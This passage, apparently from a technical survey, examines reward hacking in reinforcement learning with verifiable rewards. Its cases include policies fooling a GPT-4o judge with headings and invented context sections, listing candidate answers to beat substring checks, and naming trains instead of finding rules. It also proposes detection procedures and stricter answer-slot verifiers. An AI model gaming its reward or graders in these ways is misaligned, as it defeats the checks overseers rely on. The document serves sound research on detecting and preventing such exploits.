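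False positives also did not become more common in longer runs of 800 steps with two other model families. The evidence is good for the DeepSeek model but weaker for the Llama model, where the experiment would probably have missed a rise of four percentage points.

The held-out loss was small, but training also improved the policies by only 2.3 to 2.9 points on one set of held-out tasks and 1.6 to 1.7 points on the other. The data do not rule out a loss of 0.75 points, which would be roughly a third of that improvement. The experiment rules out a collapse at this scale, but not a meaningful reduction in how much the policy learned.

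### Why the outcomes differ

Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, suggest that training tends to make a wrong answer more common if it earns reward on most questions, and rarer if it earns reward on only a few.

One experiment used single-digit multiplication and a model of about 100,000 parameters, small enough that the probability of every possible answer could be calculated. For each of 64 questions, the verifier accepted the correct product and one wrong two-digit number. The experiment varied how many questions shared the same wrong number while keeping the total number of errors constant.

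Before training, wrong answers made up about 13% of the probability the model gave to rewarded answers. When the verifier rewarded a different wrong number for each question, training reduced this share to 2.5%, and accuracy reached 97%. When it rewarded the same wrong number for all 64 questions, the share ended at 16% and accuracy at 84%. The rise from 13% to 16% is within the margin of error, but under GRPO with groups of eight, wrong answers' share rose by 66 percentage points when all questions shared a wrong number and fell by 10 points when each had its own.

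The number of questions sharing an error matters because the model uses the same parameters to answer every question. Suppose the verifier accepts 07 on only one question. On the other 63, an answer of 07 earns less than average, so training makes it less likely. Because the parameters are shared, 07 also becomes less likely on the question where it earns a reward. If the verifier accepts 07 on every question, none of them has this effect. When Li and colleagues gave each question its own copy of the model, the number of questions sharing an error no longer made a clear difference.

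This could explain why trigger words, which earned reward on every question, did much more harm than gaps in the tests for particular tasks. Together with conditional advantage, this idea accounts for much of the variation between the experiments.

| What the verifier wrongly rewards | Does it work on every question? | Does it tend to go with good answers? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word "python" | Yes | No | Collapse |
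| The word "Certainly" | Yes | Yes | Plateau |
| Citing extra features | Yes | Partly, since recall stays high but precision falls | True reward slightly below its starting level |
| Any mention of the reference answer (GSM8K) | Yes, though the answer changes | Yes | No collapse in 100 steps |
| Wrong programs that pass weak tests | No | No | Little change in held-out accuracy |

Li and colleagues present their account as a hypothesis, because they did not measure how widely errors were shared in the earlier studies. In their own experiment, a high enough learning rate made even single-question errors more common. Under their account, false positives from leaky tests should also become rarer, but in most of those runs their share stayed about the same. Differences in training length, starting model and room for honest improvement could also explain some of the variation.

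If the account holds for larger models, developers should first fix the errors that a policy can use on many questions. Li and colleagues compared two repairs that removed the same number of wrong acceptances. Removing the shared error led to an accuracy 8 points higher than removing the scattered ones, and 38 points higher at a larger learning rate. By that standard, substring scoring would be among the first things to fix. But the shared error in their experiment was always the same two-digit number, while a list contains different candidates each time. For the result to apply to substring scoring, the policy would have to learn to list candidates across questions. Gupta and Joshi describe a similar habit in logic tasks, where policies learned to list labels instead of finding the underlying rule.

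## Telling an exploit from a real improvement with held-out scores and sampled outputs

A rise in the held-out score is good evidence of improvement only if both the questions and the scoring are independent of training. A policy that has learned to exploit a faulty answer extractor can also score well on new questions if the same extractor is used to grade them. Independent scoring doesn't solve the problem if the questions were used in training, because the policy may have memorised the answers.

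*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares training rewards with independent scores. A language model, the training verifier, rewarded responses to medical and science questions by checking them against a list of criteria, and a panel of other models checked the same responses. The researchers measured the share of criteria newly credited by the verifier during training that the panel rejected. Gupta and Joshi report that this share grew from 39% to 65% with a weak verifier on medical questions. With a stronger verifier, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

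Scores on HealthBench, an outside medical benchmark, showed the same pattern. With the weak verifier, the score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, whereas with the strong verifier it was still rising when training ended.

Scorers can be more or less independent of one another. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judges made such similar errors that together they were worth about two independent votes. Two scorers can also share a poor definition of a good answer. In the rubric experiments, even with the strong verifier, judges that did not use the rubric's criteria preferred the untrained model's response on 78.4% of prompts.

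### A sudden rise on unseen questions

*When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes one of 16 runs in a project on teaching models to decline unanswerable questions. Qwen3-4B was trained with GRPO on HotpotQA alone, and GPT-4o supplied the reward by comparing each response with the reference answer. The held-out test, SimpleQA, consisted of short factual questions not used in training, but GPT-4o scored those responses too.

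For about 400 steps, GPT-4o accepted around 5% of the policy's SimpleQA responses. Over the next few hundred steps, the training curve climbed to about 95%. The HotpotQA score rose from about 30% to about 95% in the same period. There was no similar rise in any of the other 15 runs.

Su then examined end-of-training responses to a fixed sample of 150 SimpleQA questions. GPT-4o accepted 31.3% of them, far below the 95% on the training curve. Su calls the final sample the cleaner snapshot but does not explain the difference. Either figure would be a large improvement if it were real, but only 6.7% of the responses contained the reference answer or its significant words, slightly less than before training.

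| Model and training | Contained the reference answer | Accepted by GPT-4o | Share of accepted responses without the reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 8.0% | 5.3% | 12% |
| Qwen3-4B, HotpotQA only | 6.7% | 31.3% | 85% |
| Qwen3-4B, mixed tasks | 10.0% | 4.7% | 29% |
| Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA only | 4.0% | 4.0% | 33% |

In the second row, GPT-4o accepted 47 of the 150 responses, and about 40 of those did not contain the reference answer. The pattern was the same on HotpotQA, where GPT-4o accepted 50.7% of responses and 16.0% contained the answer.

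Su's check is a form of substring scoring. It worked as a diagnostic because training had not rewarded the policy for passing it. The match rate did not rise even though the policy's responses had become much longer, which should have produced more accidental matches. The check can miss a correct answer that is worded differently, so a few of the 40 may have been right, but the other three models in the table had only one or two such cases each. Training had, however, rewarded the policy for satisfying GPT-4o. Huang and colleagues had used GPT-4o to expose a policy that was fooling a smaller verifier, but here the policy was fooling GPT-4o.

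Su then had GPT-4o judge the same responses five more times to test whether its verdicts were inconsistent. It accepted 33.1% of the SimpleQA responses on average, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points, and 95% to 97% of responses got the same verdict every time. The error was therefore systematic, and repeated judging alone can't detect a systematic error because it measures a judge's consistency, not its accuracy.

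Reading the outputs showed that the policy had started writing headings, bullet points, bold text and sections labelled "Key context". On HotpotQA, 59% of its responses had headings, compared with at most 22% in any other run, and 55% had an invented context section, compared with at most 13%.

To test whether this layout caused the higher scores, Su had GPT-4o add structure to the responses without changing the answers, then judge them again. In a second test, GPT-5 did the rewriting. The table gives the percentage of responses that GPT-4o accepted.

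| Responses from | Questions | Original | Rewritten by GPT-4o | Rewritten by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | SimpleQA | 5.3 | 17.3 | 20.0 |
| Mixed tasks | SimpleQA | 4.7 | 16.7 | 22.0 |
| HotpotQA only | SimpleQA | 31.3 | 41.3 | 30.0 |
| Untrained model | HotpotQA | 24.0 | 31.3 | 36.0 |
| Mixed tasks | HotpotQA | 24.0 | 36.7 | 39.3 |
| HotpotQA only | HotpotQA | 50.7 | 46.7 | 45.3 |

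Rewriting raised the scores of the two ordinary models by 7 to 17 points. The HotpotQA-only policy lost points in three of its four tests, presumably because its responses already had the layout that GPT-4o favoured. It gained 10 points in the other test, on SimpleQA, which Su's explanation does not account for. The rewriting models may also have corrected some answers despite their instructions. Checking the rewritten responses for the reference answer would have shown whether they did.

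Su has since replaced the long grading prompt with a five-line prompt that checks only whether the two answers have the same meaning, and has not seen reward hacking again in many further runs. This is encouraging, but 15 of the 16 runs with the old prompt also showed none.

### Gains from moving the answer

A held-out gain can also mislead when the policy has not exploited anything. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) compared released RLVR models with their base models on multiple-choice questions outside mathematics. In one example from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, both models correctly chose option B. The base model answered in a sentence, and the RLVR model put the letter in a box. An extractor that reads only boxed answers marks the first wrong and the second right.

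Lyu scored the same outputs twice, once with an extractor copied from public code and once with a fixed extractor that accepts a stated answer in either place. The difference between the two results is the format gain:

format gain = gain under the public extractor − gain under the fixed extractor

On 500 ARC-Challenge questions, the RLVR model beat its base model by 30.6 points under a box-only extractor and by 9.8 points under the fixed one. Formatting therefore accounted for 20.8 points, or 68%, of the reported gain.

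Even the 9.8-point gain is probably an overestimate. The fixed extractor found no answer in 56 of the base model's outputs, compared with 7 of the RLVR model's. A different public extractor, which also picks up letters from the text, gave a gain of only 1.0 point. Language models that read the responses to 80 of the questions scored both models at 90.0% accuracy. On these questions, training may have changed little except where in the response the answer appeared.

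The pattern held across four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models and three benchmarks. The average gain was 22.5 points under the public extractors and 4.0 under the fixed one, so 82% of the gain under the public extractors was format gain. Using language models as independent readers gave an estimate of 77%. These models received the question, the options and one response, but not the correct answer or which model had written the response. The sample was too small to tell whether 77% and 82% really differ.

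When their outputs had a readable answer, the base models used a box 26.6% of the time, compared with 58.3% for the RLVR models. On free-form mathematics, where both kinds of model boxed nearly every answer, extractors that read only boxed answers produced almost no format gain.

The result did not extend to the only larger pair with gains to analyse, Qwen2.5-32B and a version trained with DAPO. This pair's format share was 2.1% (95% interval −18.5% to 19.9%). The base model already boxed nearly every answer when the prompt asked for it. With only one such pair, Lyu cannot tell whether size, training method or base model explains the difference. The format share also varies with the prompt. One 7-billion-parameter pair had a share of 86% to 88% on one benchmark under the main prompts, but 31% under another prompt in a pilot.

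The 82% is also not an estimate for published results, because Lyu chose the prompts and applied some extractors to benchmarks the extractors' developers had not used them on. But the same thing could happen in published work. Lyu surveyed 18 recent releases and found 17 results on multiple-choice tests outside the training subject, at least 13 of which were scored by extracting answers from generated text.

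A format gain reflects a fault in the comparison, not reward hacking, if the policy is simply following an instruction to box its answers. The comparison is faulty because the extractor misses more of the base model's correct answers than of the trained model's. A strict extractor can also hide a real improvement, as it would have in the GSM8K experiment described earlier, where the policy stopped using answer tags.

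### Retesting an output on an equivalent task

Researchers can expose an exploit with a second scorer, or by changing the task slightly and seeing whether the same output still works. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) used the second method in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* to test the label-listing habit mentioned at the end of the previous section.

Each task described a set of trains, with features such as the colours of their cars, and listed which trains were going east. The model had to write a logical rule that explained the directions, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The ordinary verifier checked only whether the rule gave the right direction for every train in the task. A model could therefore pass by naming each eastbound train, as in "train0 goes east, train3 goes east".

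Helff and colleagues tested each output again after renaming the trains and cars (train0 might become t1) while keeping colours and other features the same. A general rule still works on the renamed task, but a list of the original names fails because those names no longer exist. An output that passes the first test and fails the second is a shortcut. The method needs only the model's output, so it works on commercial models whose internals are private.

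The table shows results for some of the models. There were 1,000 tasks, of which 250 were in the hardest group.

| Model | Hardest tasks solved with a general rule | Shortcuts on the hardest tasks | Shortcuts on all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 44% | 59 | 83 |
| GPT-5 mini, low reasoning effort | 8% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 184 | 368 |
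| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2% | 7 | 13 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0 | 0 |

On the hardest tasks, the ordinary verifier would have given GPT-5 nano a score of about 77%, although the model found a general rule in only 3% of them. Testing on new tasks would not have exposed the problem, because listing names works on any task of this kind.

None of the models that Helff and colleagues classed as trained without RLVR took shortcuts, but neither did two of the three OLMo models trained with RLVR, and the training method of OpenAI's models is assumed. The OLMo model that did take shortcuts, OLMo-3.1 32B, had the same kind of training as OLMo-3 32B but for longer, which suggests that shortcuts can emerge late in training.

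A training comparison gives stronger evidence about the cause because its two runs differed only in the verifier. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model for about 500 steps, one rewarded by the ordinary verifier and the other by the test with renamed objects. With the ordinary verifier, the two scores rose together until about step 250. The ordinary score then kept climbing while the renamed-task score levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. The gap stayed near zero in the run rewarded by the renamed-object test. The experiment covers only one model and one kind of task.

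Some shortcuts were hard to spot by eye. GPT-5 once wrote a rule that looked general, but its conditions named individual cars from the task. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) also warns that the reasoning behind an exploit can look plausible. The detector it proposes uses the model's internal computations and improved detection by more than 25% relative to methods such as monitoring the written reasoning.

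A similar test for substring scoring would replace the reference answer with a plausible wrong one. The completion "The total could be 1, 16, 17 or 29" matches the correct answer, 17, but it would also match 16 or 29, while a completion that says only "17" would match neither. If matches with wrong answers increase during training along with matches with the right one, the policy is probably listing more possible answers.

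### Real gains that the reward did not teach

Even when an independent scorer confirms that a policy has improved on new questions, the reward may not have taught it to solve them. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several rewards that had little or no connection to correctness. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

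| What earned the reward | Change in MATH-500 accuracy, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | +29.1 |
| The untrained model's most common answer | +27.1 |
| A particular incorrect answer | +24.1 |
| A coin toss | +21.4 |
| Any box with something in it | +13.8 |

Accuracy rose by 21.4 points even though a coin toss decided each reward. A policy cannot hack such a reward, because its average is one half whatever the policy writes.

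Shao and colleagues attribute much of the rise in accuracy to a habit the model already had. Before training, it wrote Python code in 65% of its responses, though it couldn't run the code. Responses with code were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for those without. Training with coin-toss rewards raised the share with code to 95.6%. Prompting alone produced part of the gain. When the researchers made the model begin its responses with "Let's solve this using Python", accuracy rose to 64.4%.

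Rewarding the word "python" by itself also improved this model, but it caused a collapse in Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments. Conditional advantage can explain the difference, because code accompanied correct answers in this model and wrong answers in those experiments.

It is less clear why random rewards would favour any particular behaviour. Shao and colleagues point to GRPO's clipping rule, which limits how far a token's probability can rise in proportion to its current value. With a limit of 20%, a probability of 0.5 can rise only to 0.6. For a probability of 0.85, the cap would be 1.02, which is above the maximum possible probability, so clipping never limits its rise. Random updates might therefore favour what the model already tends to write. Without clipping, random rewards no longer raised accuracy reliably.

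In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that this effect is too small to serve as a learning signal. They also found gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, whereas Shao and colleagues had seen little or no benefit outside the Qwen family.

Another explanation is test contamination, meaning the model saw the test questions before RLVR began. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the problem exactly in 54.6% of cases, and its continuation contained the correct answer in 53.6%. For Llama3.1-8B the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a newer test, LiveMathBench, Qwen's figures fell to 0.0% and 2.0%.

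Wu and colleagues then trained the same Qwen model on randomly generated arithmetic that could not have been in its earlier training data. Correct rewards produced steady improvement, random rewards gave small, unstable gains at best, and rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse. These results fit the contamination explanation but do not prove it, because long calculations differ from competition problems in other ways. The team also had to use a graded reward for near misses, because the model rarely got the exact answer.

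Part of the apparent gain may come from measuring the starting score too low. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's base models did much worse on MATH-500 with the official chat template than without it. Without it, the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B did about as well as the trained versions. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu reviewed seven prominent papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, and found that most reported much lower starting scores than official or standardised evaluations did. In several cases, the trained model was worse than the starting model under a proper evaluation.

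*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) shows that the effect of random rewards extends beyond Qwen. In its experiment, a version of OLMo-2 was trained on strings of random tokens, preceded by an instruction to solve the maths problem and show its reasoning. With coin-toss rewards, held-out accuracy rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. The result was sharply different without the instruction. The training prompts contained no actual maths problems, so the model could not have learned any mathematics from them. However, the instruction also specified how to write the final answer, so some of the rise may come from better answer formatting.

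These explanations can all be partly right, and researchers still disagree about how much each matters. Testing models on new questions reduces the problem. On AIME 2025, which was held after the models' training data ended, Shao and colleagues found that rewards unrelated to correctness changed accuracy by only −0.4 to +4.5 points, and correct rewards had a clear advantage.

A policy trained with substring scoring could improve under a strict, independent scorer even if the substring reward didn't cause the improvement. To check for this, a developer can train the same starting model with random rewards and see how much it improves. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends such runs as controls, along with tests on several model families.

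### A procedure for checking a run

Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting an independent reward alongside the training reward and measuring the verifier's error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training. For a policy trained by answer matching, a developer could proceed as follows.

1. Before training, search the extractor for false positives, as *Before the Model Learns the Bug* recommends. Then collect the starting model's completions on a few hundred questions written after its training data ended, and record how often the extractor finds an answer at all.
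2. At regular checkpoints, have the policy answer the same questions with the same prompt, sampling settings and token limit. Score each completion with the training extractor and with an independent scorer that recognises an answer in any format.
3. Count the distinct candidate answers in each completion, and track completion length and the share of completions that settle on one answer.
4. Read at least 20 completions chosen at random from each checkpoint, and a separate sample of those on which the two scorers disagree.
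5. If a pattern appears, change one thing and score again. Rewriting the layout tests for a bias towards style, and substituting a wrong reference answer tests for lists.
6. Before crediting the reward with a real gain, compare it with a control run that used random or format-only rewards, and repeat the test on another model family.

Independent scoring does not have to cover every response. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* derives a way to correct training using correctness labels for only some of the responses.

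Counting every number in a completion as a candidate would penalise long calculations, so it is better to count only distinct values presented as possible answers, treating 17 and 17.0 as the same. "The total could be 1, 16, 17 or 29" then has four candidates, and the first completion in the apple example has two, 17 in the box and 16 in the tags. An average of two candidates could mean that every completion gives two, or that one in ten gives eleven and the rest give one, so the share of completions with more than one candidate is also worth recording. A rise in either measure does not prove an exploit, because a policy that checks its work may consider several values before choosing the right one.

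Twenty completions are enough to find a common behaviour. If 20% of completions show it, the chance of seeing it at least once in 20 is

1 − 0.8^20 ≈ 0.99

A sample of 20 completions has a 64% chance of including a behaviour present in 5% of completions, and an 18% chance of including one present in 1%. Raising the chance to 95% takes 59 and 299 completions respectively. These figures assume that the reader recognises the behaviour on sight, but the disguised rule from GPT-5 shows that the reader may not. Reading the completions on which the scorers disagree is more efficient. In the run that Su examined, responses accepted without containing the reference answer made up about 27% of all the final SimpleQA responses but about 93% of the disagreements.

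The scores and counts together suggest what has happened.

| Score from the training extractor | Score from the independent scorer | Other signs | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises about as much | Random-reward control improves much less | Real improvement due to the reward |
| Rises | Rises about as much | Random-reward control improves equally | Existing habits or memorised questions |
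| Rises | Rises much less | More candidates per completion, or a new style | Some improvement and some exploitation |
| Rises | Flat or falling | More candidates per completion, or a new style | Exploit |
| Rises | Flat | Extractor finds an answer more often than before | Format gain |
| Falls | Rises | Extractor finds an answer less often than before | Real improvement that the extractor misses |

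Small differences between the scores can be noise, since a score near 30% on 150 questions has a standard error of almost 4 points. Because both scorers judge the same completions, counting how often each accepts a response the other rejects is more informative. In Su's sample, GPT-4o accepted about 40 responses that lacked the reference answer and rejected only about 3 that contained it, an imbalance far too large to be due to chance.

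## Scoring only a marked final answer: rules, gains and remaining gaps

A stricter verifier scores only the answer slot, the marked place for the final answer, so guesses listed in the reasoning earn no reward. Monitoring can reveal that a policy has begun to list guesses, but only after training has already rewarded it for doing so.

### The rule as an algorithm

The completion must contain exactly one answer slot, at the end, with both its opening and closing marks. The verifier parses a single value from the slot and tests whether it is equivalent to the reference answer. A completion gets zero if it breaks the format rules or if its answer is not equivalent.

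```
def reward(completion, reference):
    slots = find_slots(completion)           # complete pairs of marks
    if len(slots) != 1 or has_stray_marks(completion):
        return 0
    slot = slots[0]
    if is_blank(slot.text_before) or not is_blank(slot.text_after):
        return 0
    value = parse_one_value(slot.content)    # None for a list, range or sentence
    if value is None:
        return 0
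    return 1 if equivalent(value, reference) else 0
```

| Condition | What a policy could do without it |
|---|---|
| Score only the slot | List candidates in the reasoning, or write so many numbers that one matches by chance |
| Exactly one slot | Put a different guess in each of several slots, if the verifier accepts a match in any of them |
| Closed slot | Open a slot and keep writing, so that a lenient extractor takes in everything that follows |
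| Nothing after the slot | Give an answer, then withdraw it or offer another |
| Reasoning before the slot | Guess at once and skip the calculation |
| One value | Write "16 or 17" |
| Equivalence instead of a substring match | Earn credit for 170 when the reference answer is 17 |
| Zero otherwise | Collect credit for format without solving the problem |

The condition on reasoning is weak, because a single word before the slot satisfies it.

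Under this rule, a policy does best by stating its most probable answer. In the earlier example, four candidates had probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. Let p_k be the probability that candidate k is correct, with p_1 the largest, and let q_k be how often the policy puts candidate k in the slot. Then

expected reward = q_1 p_1 + q_2 p_2 + … + q_K p_K ≤ p_1

The q values add up to at most 1, so the sum cannot exceed the largest p. Always giving the first choice earns 0.40. Choosing at random in proportion to the probabilities earns 0.30, and putting a list in the slot earns nothing. If the equivalence test makes no mistakes, the policy can earn more than 0.40 only by becoming more accurate.

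Scoring only the final answer has the side effect that a guess always beats no answer. A policy with only a 10% chance of being right still gains 0.1 on average by answering. *Interleaved Reasoning for Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) penalises wrong answers, but a guess still scores better than no answer. Before scaling, its accuracy reward is 2.0 for a correct answer, −1.5 for a wrong one and −2.0 for one that the program cannot parse. If an explicit "I don't know" earned 0 instead, the policy would gain by answering only when its chance of being right exceeded 1.5/3.5, or about 43%.

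The argument shows which policy is best, but not whether training will find it, and there is little direct evidence. In the small GSM8K experiment described earlier, the model trained with strict tags answered one more question correctly, out of 50, than the model trained with lenient matching. The larger systems below used slots as one part of a training recipe, so their results do not isolate the slot's effect.

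### Slots in published systems

*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes asking the model to put its final answer in a box when a mathematics problem has a definite result, and says that checking answers by rules is resistant to manipulation. *DeepSeek-R1* also uses a box, but its separate format reward applies to the tags around the reasoning, not the box.

*Magistral* (2025), the report on Mistral's first reasoning model, describes a procedure close to the algorithm above. The response must begin with an opening thinking tag and contain exactly one pair of thinking tags, and the section after the reasoning must contain a box. A response that fails any of these checks gets zero without further grading. One that passes gets 0.1, and a correct answer adds 0.9. The verifier reads only the last box, so extra boxes add no reward. Text may follow the last box.

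Mistral also chose problems to suit its verifier. It removed proofs, multi-part questions and other problems that rules could not check reliably, which cut the collection from about 699,000 problems to 501,000. It rewrote multiple-choice questions as open ones, because a model can guess the right letter out of four even when only the marked answer is scored. It also dropped problems on which most of a model's answers agreed with each other but not with the reference answer. In such cases the reference may be wrong, and a strict verifier would then reward the wrong answer.

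*GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* compares requiring the policy to mark its final answer with having a language model extract it. Extraction lets the policy write in a natural style and worked on simple questions, but it often failed as questions became more varied. Some answers also looped or ran on so long that the extracting model could not handle them. The GLM-V Team therefore required marks around the final answer. The usual box command was hard to parse when the answer was a complex function call, so the team added two tokens to the vocabulary to mark the answer's start and end.

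A careless parser can miss even simple answers. An example in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) matches only boxes with no braces inside, so it misses `\boxed{\frac{1}{2}}`, the LaTeX code for a boxed one half. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) avoids this error by tracking nested braces.

The training library verl has the same flexible and strict modes for GSM8K as XTuner. In the strict mode, "#### 16 or 17" counts as 16, so the second guess is ignored. But the hash signs have no closing mark, and the strict mode does not require the number to come at the end of the completion.

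Some recipes count the marks, but only part of the reward depends on the count. *Jigsaw-R1* (2025), which trains models on visual puzzles, gives a format reward of 0.5 if each tag appears exactly once and in the right order, and a separate accuracy reward of up to 1. *PrAg-PO* (2026) gives some of its format rewards only if a phrase such as "Therefore, the final answer is" occurs exactly once. By contrast, *Mags-RL* (2026) multiplies the accuracy reward by a format check, so a correct answer without properly ordered tags earns no accuracy reward.

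### Last-token scoring

Last-token scoring reduces the answer slot to a single token. It suits multiple-choice letters and numbers that the tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, represents as one token. Some tokenisers give every digit its own token, while others group up to three digits into one.

When an answer is longer than one token, the verifier checks only the last token. If each digit is a token and the reference answer is 17, then 7, 27 and 107 all pass. A random final digit matches one time in ten, so a policy that is right 40% of the time, and whose wrong answers end in random digits, would get an average verifier reward of 0.4 + 0.6/10 = 0.46.

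A policy can also learn to do better than chance on the last digit alone. The last digit of 37 × 48 depends only on 7 × 8 = 56, so the policy can earn the full reward with any answer ending in 6, without working out the full product, 1,776.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (September 2026) includes an experiment with a verifier of this kind. The model received six digits, each 1 or 2, and a table for replacing each digit with a pair of digits. It had to put the resulting 12 digits in a single answer field on the last line. The format rules were strict, but the verifier compared only the final two digits. A random 12-digit answer would pass one time in four but be entirely correct only one time in 4,096.

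Each prompt contained a hint with the correct final pair and a wrong beginning. The researchers first fine-tuned Qwen2-0.5B on a mixture of correct solutions (30%), copied hints (30%) and answers with a wrong ending (40%). They then ran 20 rounds of GRPO, with 16 completions per round. In some runs they also audited accepted answers by checking all 12 digits, and adjusted the update to make accepted errors less likely. The table gives results on test prompts after training, averaged over five seeds.

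| Training | Accepted by the verifier | Entirely correct |
|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | 69.5% | 30.5% |
| GRPO | 99.4% | 2.2% |
| GRPO with every accepted answer audited | 98.9% | 97.2% |
| GRPO with a quarter of accepted answers audited | 99.5% | 95.2% |

Plain GRPO nearly eliminated correct answers, even though the slot was in the right place and the format was exact. The hint and the demonstrations of copying made the shortcut easy to find, so the experiment shows that training can amplify a known shortcut, but it doesn't show that a policy would discover one unaided. The audits are encouraging for tasks where a full comparison is resource-intensive, since each run needed only 72 audited answers on average at the lowest audit rate.

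### Correct answers outside the slot

The rule's main drawback is that a correct answer in the wrong place gets no reward. In the GSM8K experiment, strict tag matching missed more than two thirds of the untrained model's correct answers. Under GRPO, this can leave many groups with no reward. Suppose a policy is right 30% of the time and, independently, uses the slot 30% of the time. A group of eight then has a 53% chance of containing at least one rewarded completion, compared with 94% if the policy always used the slot.

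The simplest remedy is to teach the model the format before reinforcement learning, as the GLM-V Team did by fine-tuning on reasoning examples in a standard format. This takes extra data but leaves the reward unchanged.

Another remedy is to reward the model for using the required format. The schemes below differ in how much they reward format when the answer is wrong, and in whether they reward a correct answer in the wrong format. *CAS* (2026) trains a search agent, and *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) trains models to reason more briefly. The figures for *Magistral* exclude its small adjustments for length and language.

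| Scheme | Correct, right format | Correct, wrong format | Wrong, right format | Wrong, wrong format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The algorithm above | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *Magistral* | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| *CAS* | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0, or 0.1 with answer tags |
| *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* | 1.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |

The last scheme gives almost full reward for a correct answer in the wrong format. Its verifier therefore has to find the answer somewhere in the response, which brings back the extraction problem that a marked answer slot is meant to solve.

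Verma warns that a policy can collect format points while failing the problem, and recommends multiplying the format score by correctness instead of adding the two, so that a well-formatted wrong answer earns about as little as a badly formatted one. The example in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* adds them, giving 0.2 for the word "Step" or "Therefore" and 0.3 for any answer that the program can extract. A completion containing only "Therefore, the answer is \boxed{0}" would earn 0.5 on every question where 0 is wrong.

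*Structure Over Scale* limits the total format bonus to 0.75 to prevent reward hacking. A correct answer earns 1, so it is worth more than perfect formatting. On questions that the policy cannot solve, however, formatting is still the only source of reward.

GRPO can also magnify a small bonus. Suppose none of eight completions is correct, but four have the right format and earn 0.1 for it. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.05, so the advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if four completions had been correct and earned 1. *Magistral* mostly avoids this by subtracting the group's mean but dividing by a standard deviation taken over a larger batch, so a difference of 0.1 within a group still counts about a tenth as much as a difference of 1.

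A third remedy is a fallback extractor. If the program in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* finds no box, it takes the text after "final answer" or "answer". It then requires an exact match, so "answer: 16 or 17" still gets no reward. But the fallback weakens the incentive to box answers, and each added pattern can introduce extraction errors. A developer could instead record the fallback's result for monitoring and leave it out of the reward.

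Completions that run out of space never reach the answer slot, so they need a different solution. When the reasoning gets too long, the GLM-V Team inserts the end-of-thinking mark, which prompts the model to give an answer the verifier can score. The team found that this taught the policy to answer after any amount of thinking. Mistral deducts up to 0.1 from the reward as a completion approaches its length limit.

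### Several values in one slot

The padded answers in *MaskSearch* showed that a model can still hedge inside the answer slot if the comparison is loose. A rule that only checks whether the slot contains the correct answer would accept "16 or 17" if either number is correct, so the parser must reject anything other than one value.

What counts as "one value" depends on the question. If an equation has the solutions 1 and 3, the correct value is the set containing both. The verifier can infer this from the reference answer and require exactly the same members, so that "1, 3 and 5" fails. *Saliency-R1* (2025), which trains a model to pick out regions of images, allows exactly one tagged region in the answer for one of its tasks and one or more for the other two.

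Vague answers are harder to exclude when a language model compares an answer with the reference. The policy in the GLM-V Team's pilot gave the reply "a correct number between 0 and 10", and it answered a relativity question about speed with "a velocity very close to the speed of light". A numerical parser would reject both replies. The exploits appeared after more than 500 training iterations, so a short trial might have missed them. Different subjects also need different tests. The GLM-V Team notes that 43 and 43.0 are the same answer in mathematics but not when the task is to copy text from an image.

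If a task calls for several answers, separate slots are safer than a list in one slot. *Vector Policy Optimization* (Bahlous-Boldi, Puri and colleagues, 2026) trains models to write three candidates, each in its own numbered slot, from which a search program can later choose. The parser ignores any slot after the third and gives zero for one that is missing or unreadable. During training it also replaces duplicates with zeros. Otherwise, a policy could triple its reward by repeating its best answer, because the method adds up the candidates' scores.

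In one task, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues require the model to cite the paragraphs that support its answer. Two to four of the 20 paragraphs are relevant. Without a limit on citations, a policy could find all the relevant ones by citing everything. They count only the first four different citations, so a policy that picked them at random would find each relevant paragraph 20% of the time.

### Answers written before the reasoning

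A language model writes from left to right, so reasoning that comes after the answer cannot improve it. If the verifier does not check where the marked answer appears, a policy may learn to guess the answer before reasoning.

A small experiment trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct with GRPO to evaluate sums and write the result after four hash signs. The policy began putting the result before the reasoning, its completions became shorter, and accuracy fell from 0.31 to 0.16. One completion began with "#### 41", then worked out the correct result, 31. The experimenter got the reasoning back in front of the result by adding prompt examples in that order. When the experimenter also used harder problems, accuracy rose from 0.50 to 0.89 during training.

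A model that answers at once can miss the correct answer by a wide margin. *The First Impression Problem* (2025) reports making DeepSeek-R1 complete the phrase "The answer is:" without any reasoning. On a competition problem whose answer is 211, the model consistently gave numbers between 15 and 25.

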